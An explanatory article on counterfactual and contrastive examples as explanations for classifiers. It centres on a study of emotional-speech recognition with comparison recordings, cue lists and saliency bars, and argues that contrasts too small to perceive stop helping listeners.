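# Counterfactual examples as explanations for classifiers: when a contrasting example helps people and when it is too similar to help

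## What a counterfactual example is and how its usefulness is tested

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a voice clip or a photograph, to one of several classes. A counterfactual example is an input that closely resembles the one classified but belongs to a different class. If a classifier labels a recording "sad", someone who wants to know why could listen to the same actor speaking the same sentence happily and hear what changed. The instructions for raters in *iFlip* (2026), a paper on refining generated counterfactuals, give a text example in which a classifier labels "The movie was boring" negative and the counterfactual example, "The movie was great", positive.

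*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations that state which external facts a decision depended on. Their appeal is that nobody has to examine the inside of the classifier, which may hold millions of interdependent numbers. In the paper's standard example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan that she would have got if she earned £45,000. The difference between two salaries is easy to see. Voices, birds and X-rays are harder, because a person gets two examples side by side and has to find the difference herself. The pair may not help her if the examples differ in too many respects, or in one respect too faint to notice.

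### Fact and foil

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, uses the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the asker expected her to leave the door shut, but not if the asker expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

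For a classifier, the fact is the predicted class and the foil is some other class. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Its explanation for why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle can be that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. In Miller's table of features, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes but differ in the stinger and the number of wings, so an explanation for that pair would use those differences instead. A contrast lets the explainer skip whatever the two classes share, which is why the philosopher Peter Lipton held that "why this rather than that" is generally easier to answer than "why this". Lipton added that the fact and foil need a largely similar history, or the differences will not stand out.

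Researchers often treat contrastive and counterfactual explanations as the same thing. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) defines a contrastive explanation as one that clarifies the difference between two outcomes, and a counterfactual explanation as one that explores how a minimal change to the input could lead to a different outcome. The distinction matters when a classifier chooses among eight emotions, because the smallest change that stops a clip from counting as sad might make it neutral when the listener wanted a comparison with happy. With only two classes, the distinction is less clear because there is only one alternative.

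"A different class" is ambiguous too. The *iFlip* instructions tell raters that the change concerns the program's predicted label, not the true one. Other studies use the true label, for example by playing a recording in which the actor was portraying a different emotion. The two readings agree unless the classifier is wrong.

### Finding the nearest example of another class

A counterfactual is one kind of example that can explain a decision. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) tried out *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations, in interviews with 32 lay people. *EUCA* sorts examples by how their features and predictions compare with those of the input.

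| Kind of example | Features | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | similar | same or different |
| Typical | similar or different | same |
| Counterfactual | similar | different |

If a program labels a patient diabetic, a similar example is another patient with much the same readings, whatever the program predicts for that patient. A typical example is a textbook diabetic with high blood sugar, who may otherwise have little in common with the first patient. A counterfactual example is a patient who matches the first in everything except a lower blood sugar level, and whom the program labels healthy.

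In symbols, with $x$ for the input, $f$ for the classifier and $d$ for some measure of distance, the counterfactual example is

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{foil}.$$

The counterfactual for an input $x$ is the nearest input $x'$ that the classifier puts in the foil class. Wachter and colleagues search for it by minimising $\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$, where $y'$ is the output they want. The squared term penalises outputs that differ from $y'$, and they raise its weight $\lambda$ until $f(x')$ is close enough to $y'$. A score of how little the counterfactual differs from the input is usually called proximity.

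The choice of $d$ can change which counterfactual is selected, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier uses two cues, meaning nameable properties on which a person could compare two clips. The cues are loudness $L$ in decibels and speaking rate $R$ in words per second. The classifier outputs "happy" when $L + 10R$ is at least 100, and "sad" otherwise. A clip at 66 decibels and 3 words per second scores 96, so its label is "sad". Making it 4 decibels louder or 0.4 words per second faster would change the label to "happy". If $d$ adds the raw changes, the counterfactual is the faster clip at the same volume, because 0.4 is less than 4.

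That comparison sets decibels against words per second, which makes little sense. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature $k$ by that feature's median absolute deviation, the median distance of its values from their own median:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

If this spread is 8 decibels for loudness and 0.5 words per second for rate, the louder clip is at a distance of 4/8 = 0.5 and the faster clip is at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the counterfactual becomes a louder clip at the same speed. If $d$ squares the scaled changes before adding them, the counterfactual becomes a clip about 2.9 decibels louder and 0.11 words per second faster. These three choices of $d$ would give a listener three different ideas of what "happy" depends on, even though the classifier and the input are the same. Wachter and colleagues favour absolute changes over squared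 ones because the minimum then tends to alter only a few features, which people find easier to understand.

On real data, a poor choice of $d$ can produce impossible counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would bring a student's prediction to the average. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the search using unscaled squared distance returned a grade average of −1.6. After they scaled each feature by its spread, it returned a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

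A student with negative grades scores poorly on plausibility, the degree to which a counterfactual example resembles real data of its class. Implausible images can be harder to notice. The same kind of search on an image classifier tends to find adversarial perturbations, changes that people can barely perceive but that flip the output. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and they conclude that coming from a possible world matters at least as much as being close. A pair from different classes whose difference a person can barely perceive, or cannot perceive at all, is a near-identical contrast, and it counts as an excellent counterfactual under the formula.

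### Real samples and synthetic ones

One way to guarantee that a counterfactual example is plausible is to use only examples that already exist. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) choose the nearest item in the training data with a different label, on the grounds that it will always be realistic. This is called a counterfactual sample, whereas a counterfactual synthetic is made by altering the input until its class changes.

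A real recording is more realistic than a synthetic clip but tends to be farther from the input. Suppose the nearest real happy recording for the invented classifier has 72 decibels and 3.2 words per second. Its scaled distance from the input is 6/8 + 0.2/0.5 = 1.15, more than twice the synthetic clip's 0.5. It differs from the input in both cues, and probably also in the speaker, the words and the microphone, which the two cues don't measure.

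Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, argue for synthetic examples because they can remove irrelevant differences. They consider a person deciding which of two reference samples a clip is closer to, where a reference sample is any example she uses as a fixed point of comparison. In their account, the difficulty depends on the ratio of the two distances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clip lies 10 units from a happy recording and 8 from a sad one. The ratio is 1.25, so the choice is hard. If 7 units of each distance come from irrelevant differences in speaker and wording, a synthetic example that removes them leaves distances of 3 and 1, and the choice looks easy. Zhang and Lim state this as an inequality between log ratios. The geometry is sound, but the synthetic example helps a listener only while the remaining difference is audible.

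A counterfactual example also needs a generator that can make the intended change. Zhang and Lim built one to change the emotion of a clip while keeping the words and the voice, but an emotion classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7% of cases, against 12.5% for guessing among eight emotions. They judged this too low for people to use and played participants real recordings instead. This was possible because their dataset had 24 actors reading fixed sentences in different emotions, so a counterfactual sample could keep the same actor and words. Few subjects offer such matched pairs; the same bird, for example, can't be photographed as a member of another species. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) instead take a real photograph of the foil species and look for the fewest regions that, copied into the original picture, would change the classifier's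 output.

### What studies measure

Saying that an example "helps" can mean several things, and experimenters have given people quite different jobs.

Zhang and Lim had participants label the emotion in a clip with the explanation in view. They withheld the classifier's own answer because in a pilot study people could copy it instead of studying the explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. In one, participants saw photographs of meals, learned the true fat content, and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge the fat to be above a given share. In the other, different participants made that judgement themselves with the AI's recommendation on screen. The interesting cases in this second experiment are those where the AI is wrong, since a good explanation should help people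 reject bad advice as well as follow good advice.

In a teaching test, people study explanations and then classify new items without them. Goyal and colleagues showed participants a bird and one example picture from each of two species, labeled Alpha and Bravo, and asked which species the bird belonged to. Participants who chose wrongly were shown the regions that distinguish the two species. In comparison conditions, they were either told only that they were wrong or shown a saliency map, which marks the parts of the picture that mattered most to the classifier. Participants trained on nine birds and were then tested on five, without example pictures or feedback. *SCOUT* (2020) adapted the procedure by highlighting the distinguishing regions directly, so that learners could not pick up differences from elsewhere in the image. Its learners studied ten pairs of birds and then answered twenty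 two-choice questions.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) instead asked people to work out which attributes of a picture the classifier relies on, including some it should ignore. They chose this task after considering others. Asking people which property changes along a series of images, such as whether a face starts to smile, tests only whether they can read the explanation. Asking whether a classifier is fit for use failed in their pilots because people approved models they knew were biased. Sixt and colleagues also insist on a comparison group that gets something simple, in their case a grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's output, because without one, a good score might have nothing to do with the explanation.

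Finally, researchers ask people to rate the counterfactuals. Raters for *iFlip* scored each one for completeness, understandability and cohesiveness, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports ratings along several dimensions on three datasets.

### Learning about the world and learning about the classifier

Studying a bird classifier's explanations could make someone better at recognising birds or better at predicting the classifier's output. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish these outcomes in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They reviewed 32 papers that measured understanding by what people did, excluding ratings, and found that every measure concerned the true labels, the classifier's labels, or the errors where the two disagree. A teaching test on bird species measures understanding of the true labels, predicting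 outputs and finding biases require understanding the classifier, and rejecting bad advice requires understanding its errors. Zhang and Lim's labelling task does not separate these outcomes because it used only clips the classifier had labelled correctly, so the true and predicted labels were always the same.

Chen and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the classifier can improve a person's understanding of the classifier, but cannot improve her grasp of the true labels or of the classifier's errors unless she already knows something about the task. With the invented voice classifier, a listener can learn from a counterfactual clip that 4 more decibels change the output from "sad" to "happy", but not whether people who speak 4 decibels louder are in fact happier. If she knows how joy sounds, she may realise that the program uses only volume, and overrule it. Without that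 knowledge, she might adopt the program's rule, and would then predict its output better while judging people no better, or worse.

The limit seems looser for a counterfactual sample chosen by its true label. A recording of an actor asked to sound happy carries information about happy voices even without a classifier. People may therefore learn something about how emotions sound from such a pair without learning anything about how the classifier works.

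### Liking an explanation that did not help

Ratings are easy to collect, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether they can stand in for the other measures. In the study, 189 people chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security, the state pension. During practice, one group got explanations with a usable reason, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to raise the monthly payments. Another group got "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but add nothing, such as that filing at 70 brings this person the most in the long run. A third group got no explanations.

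In the test that followed, which gave no explanations, people who had read usable reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. Yet the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the program, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. People who went on to do well in the test had rated the practice session higher, so the ratings followed a participant's own performance more than the quality of the explanations. These explanations were sentences, not contrasting examples, but a pair of clips can just as easily look like an explanation and add nothing.

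Buçinca and colleagues found a sharper split when they compared explanations that showed four example pictures of meals the AI classed as similar with explanations that listed the ingredients it had recognised. Of the people making their own decisions about fat content, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the pictures and 48% with the lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people skipped the checking and went along with the AI. Of the people who only predicted the AI's output, and so had to engage with the explanations, 62% preferred the AI that showed pictures.

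*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactual explanations made people better at predicting an AI's decisions but did not reliably make them more confident.

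## Voice clips: recognising emotion with a comparison recording

Zhang and Lim tested explanations for a classifier of emotional speech, collecting both decisions and ratings. Participants heard an actor say a short sentence and named the emotion. Some could also play the same actor saying the same sentence in other emotions, and some could read a list of how the original and comparison recordings differed. People did best with both the recordings and the list. But one listener found two of the comparison recordings too similar to be useful, and another found all of them too different from the original.

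### The recordings

The recordings come from RAVDESS, a database of acted speech and song that Livingstone and Russo (2018) describe in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*. They hired 24 professional actors in Toronto to say two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door". The words suggest no particular feeling, so a listener has to go by the voice. Each actor said both sentences in eight emotions: neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised and disgusted. They performed every emotion except neutral at a normal and a strong intensity, and recorded each version twice, which makes 60 spoken recordings per actor and 1,440 in total. Zhang and Lim put their dataset at 7,356 audio clips, but that is the size of the whole database, including the songs and the silent videos.

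Livingstone and Russo played the recordings to 247 people. For speech, these raters named the intended emotion 80% of the time when they could see and hear the actor, and 62% of the time from the voice alone. From the voice alone, they recognised 91% of both neutral and strongly angry clips, but only 34% of sad clips and 29% of happy clips at normal intensity. A clip that people can't recognise as happy will not be much use for showing them what happiness sounds like.

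Even these figures come from lenient scoring, because Livingstone and Russo accepted "calm" as a correct answer for neutral clips and "neutral" for calm ones. They did not expect people to tell the two apart. They had added calm as a second baseline, similar to neutral but mildly pleasant, because neutral voices can sound slightly negative. Zhang and Lim kept calm and neutral as separate answers.

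### Three explanations for one clip

Zhang and Lim based their system, RexNet (Relatable Explanation Network), on an account of perception from psychology. In this account, people select part of what they sense, organise it into cues, and interpret the cues by comparing them with examples they remember or imagine. For example, someone looking at a cat notices the head, picks out the ears and eyes, and finds them closer to a cat's than a dog's. RexNet provides an explanation for each step.

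The classifier inside RexNet works on a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. On its own, it recognised the emotion in 75.7% of test clips. When Zhang and Lim trained it together with the parts that produce explanations, its accuracy rose to 79.5%.

For the selecting step, listeners get a saliency map in the form of a coloured bar under the words, with darker colours for the moments that mattered more to the prediction. An ordinary saliency map might highlight a moment that matters for every emotion, so Zhang and Lim discount whatever also matters for the foil:

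$$\varsigma^{y\gamma} = (1 - s^{\gamma}) \odot s^{y}$$

Here $s^{y}$ is the importance of each point in the spectrogram for the predicted emotion $y$, $s^{\gamma}$ is its importance for the foil $\gamma$, and $\odot$ means multiplying point by point. In an invented example, a moment in the word "door" has an importance of 0.9 for happy and 0.8 for sad, while a moment in "talking" has 0.6 and 0.1. The first drops to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the second only to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the bar is darker at "talking". Listeners can use the bar to find the moments that need attention, but it doesn't show what to listen for in them.

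For the interpreting step, listeners hear the contrasting clip, in which the actor expresses the foil emotion. For the organising step, they read how the two clips compare on six vocal cues. Zhang and Lim chose cues that ordinary people have words for and left out technical ones such as formant frequency. The table lists the six cues and shows how three of the emotions compare with happy.

| Cue | What it measures | Neutral | Calm | Angry |
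|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrillness | share of high-frequency energy | lower | lower | higher |
| Loudness | average amplitude | lower | lower | higher |
| Average pitch | mean fundamental frequency | lower | lower | similar |
| Pitch range | spread of the fundamental frequency | lower | lower | similar |
| Speaking rate | words per second | similar | lower | lower |
| Pauses | share of the clip spent pausing | similar | similar | higher |

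To fill in such a table, Zhang and Lim tested whether the recordings of two emotions differ on each cue across the dataset, allowing for differences between actors. They wrote "higher" or "lower" if the difference passed their significance threshold, and "similar" if it didn't. They then trained RexNet to predict these words for a pair of clips, and it got 71.9% of them right.

The right answer therefore depends on how the two emotions usually sound, and a particular pair of clips can fail to fit that answer. This may explain why a participant in one of Zhang and Lim's studies heard a happy clip and a surprised clip as having different speeds, although they were listed as similar. Zhang and Lim attribute the disagreement to how finely the person and the system distinguish the cues.

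*Relatable Explanations*, an online demo of the system, lets the user pick the foil from a menu, so the program does not have to infer which alternative they have in mind. The user can also play the comparison clip and read the list.

### Why listeners heard real recordings

Zhang and Lim first tried to generate the comparison clips with StarGAN-VC, a program that restyles a recorded voice. Its generator takes a clip and a target emotion, and is trained to produce a new clip that meets three conditions: an emotion classifier should put it in the target class, a network trained to detect fakes should classify it as real, and converting it back to the original emotion should recover the original clip. The last condition discourages the generator from changing the speaker or the words.

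The generator was better at preserving the speaker's identity than at changing the emotion. A speaker classifier picked the right actor out of 24 for 60.2% of the generated clips, compared with 4.2% by chance, but an emotion classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7%. Someone who asked for a happy version would therefore usually have heard a clip that the classifier did not label happy, and such a clip is not a counterfactual example.

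Participants heard counterfactual samples of the same actor speaking the same words. The samples were counterfactual because the actor intended a different emotion. The classifier was 75.7% accurate on real clips, so it would have assigned about a quarter of the samples to an emotion other than the one the actor intended.

Two clips of the same actor saying the same words can still differ in ways unrelated to the emotion, because each recording is a separate performance. In *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, Major and Chatterjee (2026) measured pitch, loudness and duration in all 1,440 spoken recordings. Every measure differed between emotions, but the actors also varied within an emotion. At normal intensity, the second take tended to have a higher average pitch than the first, even though the actor, sentence and emotion were the same. Recordings at strong intensity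 were also longer than those at normal intensity. A listener comparing two real clips therefore can't tell which differences come from the emotion and which come from the take.

### What people said while listening

Before running a large experiment, Zhang and Lim interviewed 14 people from a university mailing list by audio call. In each of three trials, participants heard a clip, named the emotion, saw the system's output with or without some form of explanation, and could then change their answer. They described their thoughts throughout.

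People already used much of the information in the explanations. One person recognised sadness by the "flatness of the voice", another used shrillness to tell fear from surprise, and another imagined a neutral voice to compare the clip against. They also used whether the voice rose or fell at the end, which the six cues leave out. A rise sounded like a question and suggested surprise, while a fall suggested sadness. The pitch range cue measures how much the pitch varies but not its direction, so a rising sentence and a falling one can have the same value.

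Many participants called the comparison clips "intuitive". One said it was "helpful to have a reference state". She used the clip as a starting point, then checked the intonation before deciding.

Another participant relied on similarity alone, comparing a sad clip by ear with neutral, sad and happy versions, and wrongly chose neutral. This mistake is common. Livingstone and Russo's raters took sad recordings for neutral or calm in 17% of their responses. A quiet, flat voice resembles both a sad and a neutral reference, and a listener can't tell from the references alone which resemblance matters.

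A third participant complained that the neutral and calm clips were "too similar". Zhang and Lim think the saliency bar or the cue list would have told her where and how the clips differed. This might have helped, although when compared with happy voices, neutral and calm get the same entry for every cue except speaking rate. The makers of the database had also expected people to confuse the two. Both clips were studio recordings of professional actors, so near-identical contrasts are not limited to generated examples.

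Participants had mixed reactions to the cue list. One used it to "confirm my judgment" that a voice was sad because its shrillness was low. Another found it "too abstract" compared with the clips, and a third said the list was useful mainly for reinforcing what she had heard. Zhang and Lim suggest that people take in a voice quickly and as a whole, while reading about it takes deliberate effort.

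The saliency bar, a coloured strip under the sentence, did worst. Participants were puzzled when it highlighted the gaps between words, and one made the understandable mistake of thinking it showed the tone going up and down.

### The controlled experiment

Zhang and Lim then recruited 175 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded 14 who never played a clip. They randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions: no explanation, the saliency bar, the comparison clips, the clips with the cue list, or all three explanations. That left 161 people, or about 32 per condition if the groups were equal. Because each person saw only one condition, nobody could carry over what they had learned from a better explanation.

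Participants first had to pass a screening test, which included detecting easy cue differences between two clips. They then practised on eight clips. For each one, they named the emotion unaided, named it again with the explanation, and then saw the correct answer. In the main part, they named the emotions in 16 clips with the explanation in view but were not shown the correct answers. Participants earned a bonus for naming emotions correctly within a time limit.

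Participants spread 100 points over the emotions instead of choosing one. In the tutorial's example, someone thinks a clip is 70% likely to be neutral, 20% angry and 10% surprised. She scores 70 if the actor was neutral and 20 if the actor was angry. This measure gives partial credit to people who hesitate between two emotions. It also lowers the scores of listeners who can't tell neutral from calm, because splitting the points evenly between them earns only 50 when the clip is one of the two. Livingstone and Russo would have accepted either answer.

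Zhang and Lim made many comparisons, so they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below .005. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect.

| Condition | Points on the correct emotion, against no explanation | Rated helpfulness, against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency bar | no improvement | higher, marginally (p = .0443) |
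| Clips | higher, marginally (p = .0160) | higher |
| Clips and cues | higher (p = .0007) | higher |
| All three | no improvement | higher |

Participants given all three explanations rated the system as more helpful than those given none did, but they were not significantly better at naming emotions. All five groups were equally confident in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Zhang and Lim found no significant difference in how long the groups took.

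The type of explanation mattered much less than the emotion in the clip and the listener's unaided skill. The F statistic compares the variation associated with a factor to the variation left unexplained. In Zhang and Lim's analysis, it was 4.2 for the type of explanation, 64.4 for unaided skill and 81.8 for the emotion. During practice, participants got 49.9% of the emotions right without help, though scores varied a lot from person to person. A good explanation improved people's answers, but a strongly angry clip was probably still easy without one.

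### What the cues added

The evidence that the cue list turned a weak explanation into a strong one is less firm than it looks from the p-values. Zhang and Lim compared each condition with no explanation, but they report no test of the clips alone against the clips with cues. A p-value of .0160 would be significant under the usual threshold of .05, so the two conditions may not be far apart.

There was also no condition with the cue list alone. If reading "lower loudness, lower average pitch" is enough to improve people's answers, the clips may have contributed little to the best result. The list might even give away the answer, because anger is the only emotion with higher shrillness in Zhang and Lim's comparison with happy voices. A participant who chose happy as the foil and read "higher shrillness" could have worked out that the clip was angry without listening to it. Nobody reported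 doing this, and it would take a good memory, but a group with only the list would have shown how much the text alone helped.

The participants' comments suggest that the words helped them listen. One person with the clips and cues felt she had a better sense of the speaker's pitch and loudness. Another said the list helped in working out "what qualities to try to isolate in the voice clip", and a third used it to settle cases that felt ambiguous without much effort. Someone who had only the clips objected that the explanation "doesn't elaborate at all why it's giving that determination". With only a pair of recordings, listeners have to find the difference themselves, and these people seem to have wanted a name for what they were hearing.

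It is harder to explain why adding the saliency bar removed the benefit. Participants with all three explanations had everything the most successful group had. When they described what helped, they mentioned the bar, the clips or the cues, but nobody described using them together. Zhang and Lim suspect there was too much information to focus on. In NUS Computing's *Explainable AI gets more human-centric* (2022), a feature on the study, Lim says combining explanations has benefits but "you need to be careful in fine tuning it". Chance could also explain some of the gap, since each group had only about 32 people.

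### Matching a voice to a set of references

The comments also suggest that people didn't use the comparison clips in the way the word "counterfactual" implies. One participant, already sure that a clip was angry, said it helped to hear "what this voice would sound like when angry". Another narrowed down the possible emotions, played the comparison clip for each, and said, "I rate the one that matches the highest." The interviewee who mistook sad for neutral also had a sad reference clip available.

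The reference samples seem to have included the correct emotion, so participants could look for the closest match. A contrast explains why a voice is angry rather than happy by letting the listener hear what changes between the two, whereas matching only requires noticing which sample sounds most similar. The improvement in the experiment may be due more to matching than to contrast, and Zhang and Lim's measurements don't separate the two.

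Matching fails if no reference is close enough to the clip. One participant said that the clips were "slightly far away from the sample clip, every single one of them". This complaint is plausible because Major and Chatterjee found that an actor's two takes of the same angry sentence can differ in pitch. Zhang and Lim respond that generated clips would be closer to the original. The complaint about neutral and calm was different, because that participant wanted the references to be further from each other.

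### What the study could not test

Zhang and Lim selected clips that the classifier had labelled correctly and whose explanations were coherent, so that one system's mistakes wouldn't affect their comparison of kinds of explanation. The results therefore describe explanations at their best. In ordinary use, RexNet would mislabel about one clip in five, and more than a quarter of the entries in its cue lists would be wrong.

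An explanation might be especially useful when the classifier is wrong, if it makes the mistake noticeable. *Beyond saliency* (2025) suggests a way to do this by linking the parts of a recording that influenced an emotion classifier's output with named cues such as loudness. When the classifier was right, the cues looked as expected, with fearful speech much louder than sad speech. When it was wrong, angry and sad speech hardly differed in loudness, and sad speech varied more in amplitude than angry speech did. A listener who read that a supposedly sad voice had strong swings in volume could suspect an error, but could also accept the odd description and learn something false about sadness. Zhang and Lim's participants never faced that situation.

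Another compromise in the controlled experiment was hiding the prediction to stop people from copying it. Someone using a real product would see "happy" on the screen and have to decide whether to believe it. The experiment measured whether explanations lead people towards a correct answer they haven't seen, so it doesn't show whether a contrasting clip would make them better at judging a prediction they can see.

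Most people have also been interpreting voices all their lives, so they may have little need for an explanation. One participant who mostly ignored the clips wrote, "I trust my own instincts". Zhang and Lim expect explanations to be more useful for sounds that people rarely learn to interpret, such as engine noise, and they planned to work on heart murmurs and faulty machinery next. Someone who has never heard a murmur has more to gain from a reference recording. But she would also be less able to tell a meaningful difference between recordings from an incidental one, so a list of cues might matter more to her than it did to listeners judging emotions.

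### Better synthetic speech

The 30.7% figure is for a 2018 generator, and newer programs can change the emotion of speech more convincingly. In the listening test in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), people compared pairs of clips generated from the same source speech and instruction. The only difference was that, for one clip, the experimenters had adjusted a small set of model units that respond to a given emotion. Listeners chose the adjusted clip as the better match for happiness in 69% of trials, and for anger in 54%. This task is easier than naming one of eight emotions, because listeners knew which emotion to listen for and could answer "undecided".

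More natural speech does not always convey the intended emotion more clearly. *TargetSEC* (2026) changes a voice's arousal, or how calm or worked up it sounds. Ten listeners found its output more natural than a competing system's in 67.9% of the comparisons where they had a preference. When they judged which clip better matched the intended arousal, they chose *TargetSEC* in only 55.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. *Fast-VGAN* (2025) used a test closer to Zhang and Lim's, in which listeners judged whether a converted clip sounded more like a neutral reference or a reference in the target emotion. Results were mixed for happy and sad, and the clearest conversions were to a confused tone.

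*Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) tested a system that copies the emotional style of one recording onto another. Thirty listeners gave the best scores when both recordings had the same speaker and the same words. A synthetic counterfactual is unnecessary in that case, because a real recording of the speaker saying those words in the target emotion already exists and could be played instead. A different speaker saying the same words is a more useful case, because one actor's happy reading could then provide the emotion for anybody else's voice. Listeners judged that the emotion transferred better in this case than when the speaker was the same but the words differed.

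Altering an emotional voice can also make it sound like the wrong emotion. *SEER* (2026) strengthens the emotion in a recording so that people with cochlear implants can recognise it. Its listening test used RAVDESS speech and simulated the sound of an implant. At one setting of the simulation, recognition of anger rose from 31.3% to 82.0%. Recognition of happiness rose only from 32.0% to 42.2%, and listeners called 14.8% of happy clips angry, up from 0.8%. Recognition of sadness fell from 63.3% to 60.9%, and listeners called sad clips neutral more often. Emotions are harder to recognise in this degraded sound than in ordinary listening, but a generated "happy" clip that sounds partly angry would mislead anyone using it as a reference.

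Nobody appears to have repeated Zhang and Lim's experiment, with real recordings or newer synthetic ones, and other work on explaining audio has taken different approaches. In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti and colleagues (2025) mark regions of the spectrogram to explain why a speech translation program chose one grammatical gender over the other, which is closer to the saliency bar than to a comparison clip. For *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), 20 listeners rated how closely written explanations matched clips they knew to be fake, so their ratings don't measure whether the explanations would help anyone detect a fake.

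*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), from Lim's own laboratory, is the closest successor to the voice study, though it uses tables of numbers instead of voices. It cites the voice study as evidence that counterfactual examples improve understanding, then addresses the problem of examples that differ too much from the case at hand. Its method is borrowed from estate agents, who estimate the price of a house from a similar one that has sold and then adjust for each difference, such as a larger living area. The system adjusts one attribute at a time and shows the predicted value after each step. People who saw the adjustments estimated values more accurately than people who saw only the examples. As with the clips and cues, they had an example and a description of how it differed, but they also saw how much each difference changed the predicted value.

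## Why two examples can be too similar to help

A listener may find two clips "too similar" because their classes are similar or because the change between the clips is small. Neutral and calm voices sound alike because the emotions are close, so even good recordings of them are hard to tell apart. There is still a difference to hear, and the listener may only need help finding it. But a program can alter a calm clip just enough for the classifier to output "sad", and that change may be too small for anyone to hear, however long they listen.

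A search for the nearest counterfactual example tends to produce the altered clip. There are good reasons to want a near example, so it helps to see how much similarity they justify.

### The case for a close reference

Zhang and Lim favour synthetic references over ordinary ones, such as recordings from the training data, average members of a class and voices the listener remembers. They reason that removing irrelevant differences should make it easier for a listener to tell which of two references a clip is closer to.

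Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances from the clip to two ordinary references, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ the distances to two synthetic ones. Zhang and Lim claim that

$$\left|\log\frac{\delta_1}{\delta_2}\right| > \left|\log\frac{d_1}{d_2}\right|$$

The absolute value of the logarithm is the same whichever distance is the numerator. It is 0.18 for distances of 5 and 6, and 0.69 for distances of 1 and 2. A larger value means one reference is more clearly the nearer one, which should make choosing between them easier. Zhang and Lim did not test this argument on listeners, who heard only real recordings.

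The inequality depends only on the ratio, which would be enough if people's errors grew in proportion to the distance they were judging. For many quantities they roughly do, a regularity psychologists call Weber's law. But some error remains however small the distance is, because cheap headphones, a noisy room and the limits of hearing make every comparison a little less accurate.

An invented illustration combines the two kinds of error. Suppose that a listener's judgement of a distance $d$ has a random, normally distributed error with variance

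$$0.25 + (0.2d)^2$$

The second term is the proportional error, with a standard deviation of 20% of the distance. The first is a fixed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If she judges the two distances independently and picks the reference that seems nearer, her chance of being right is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d_2 - d_1}{\sqrt{0.5 + 0.04\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2)}}\right)$$

where $d_1$ is the smaller distance and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the gap between the distances is zero, $P$ is 50%. As the gap outgrows the error, $P$ approaches 100%.

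| Distances to the two references | Ratio | Correct choices | Correct choices without the fixed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1.2 | 72% | 74% |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 88% | 99% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 2 | 56% | 99% |

Zhang and Lim have in mind the improvement from distances of 5 and 6 to distances of 1 and 2. Each distance loses four units of irrelevant difference, the gap between them stays at 1, and the listener does better. At distances of 0.1 and 0.2, however, she does little better than chance, because the gap is now a fifth of the fixed error. The ratio is still 2, so by their inequality the choice should be as easy as it was at 1 and 2.

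Removing irrelevant differences does no harm in this model. If the nearer reference were identical to the clip and the other were 1 unit away, she would be right 91% of the time. Her accuracy falls when the difference she is supposed to notice shrinks. A search for the nearest counterfactual shrinks that difference along with the irrelevant ones, because it penalizes every change.

### Perceptual thresholds

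Psychologists call the smallest difference that people reliably detect a threshold. They often set it at the difference people judge correctly 75% of the time, in a task where guessing would give 50%. In the illustration, if one reference is almost identical to the clip, the other has to be about half a unit away for the listener to be right 75% of the time.

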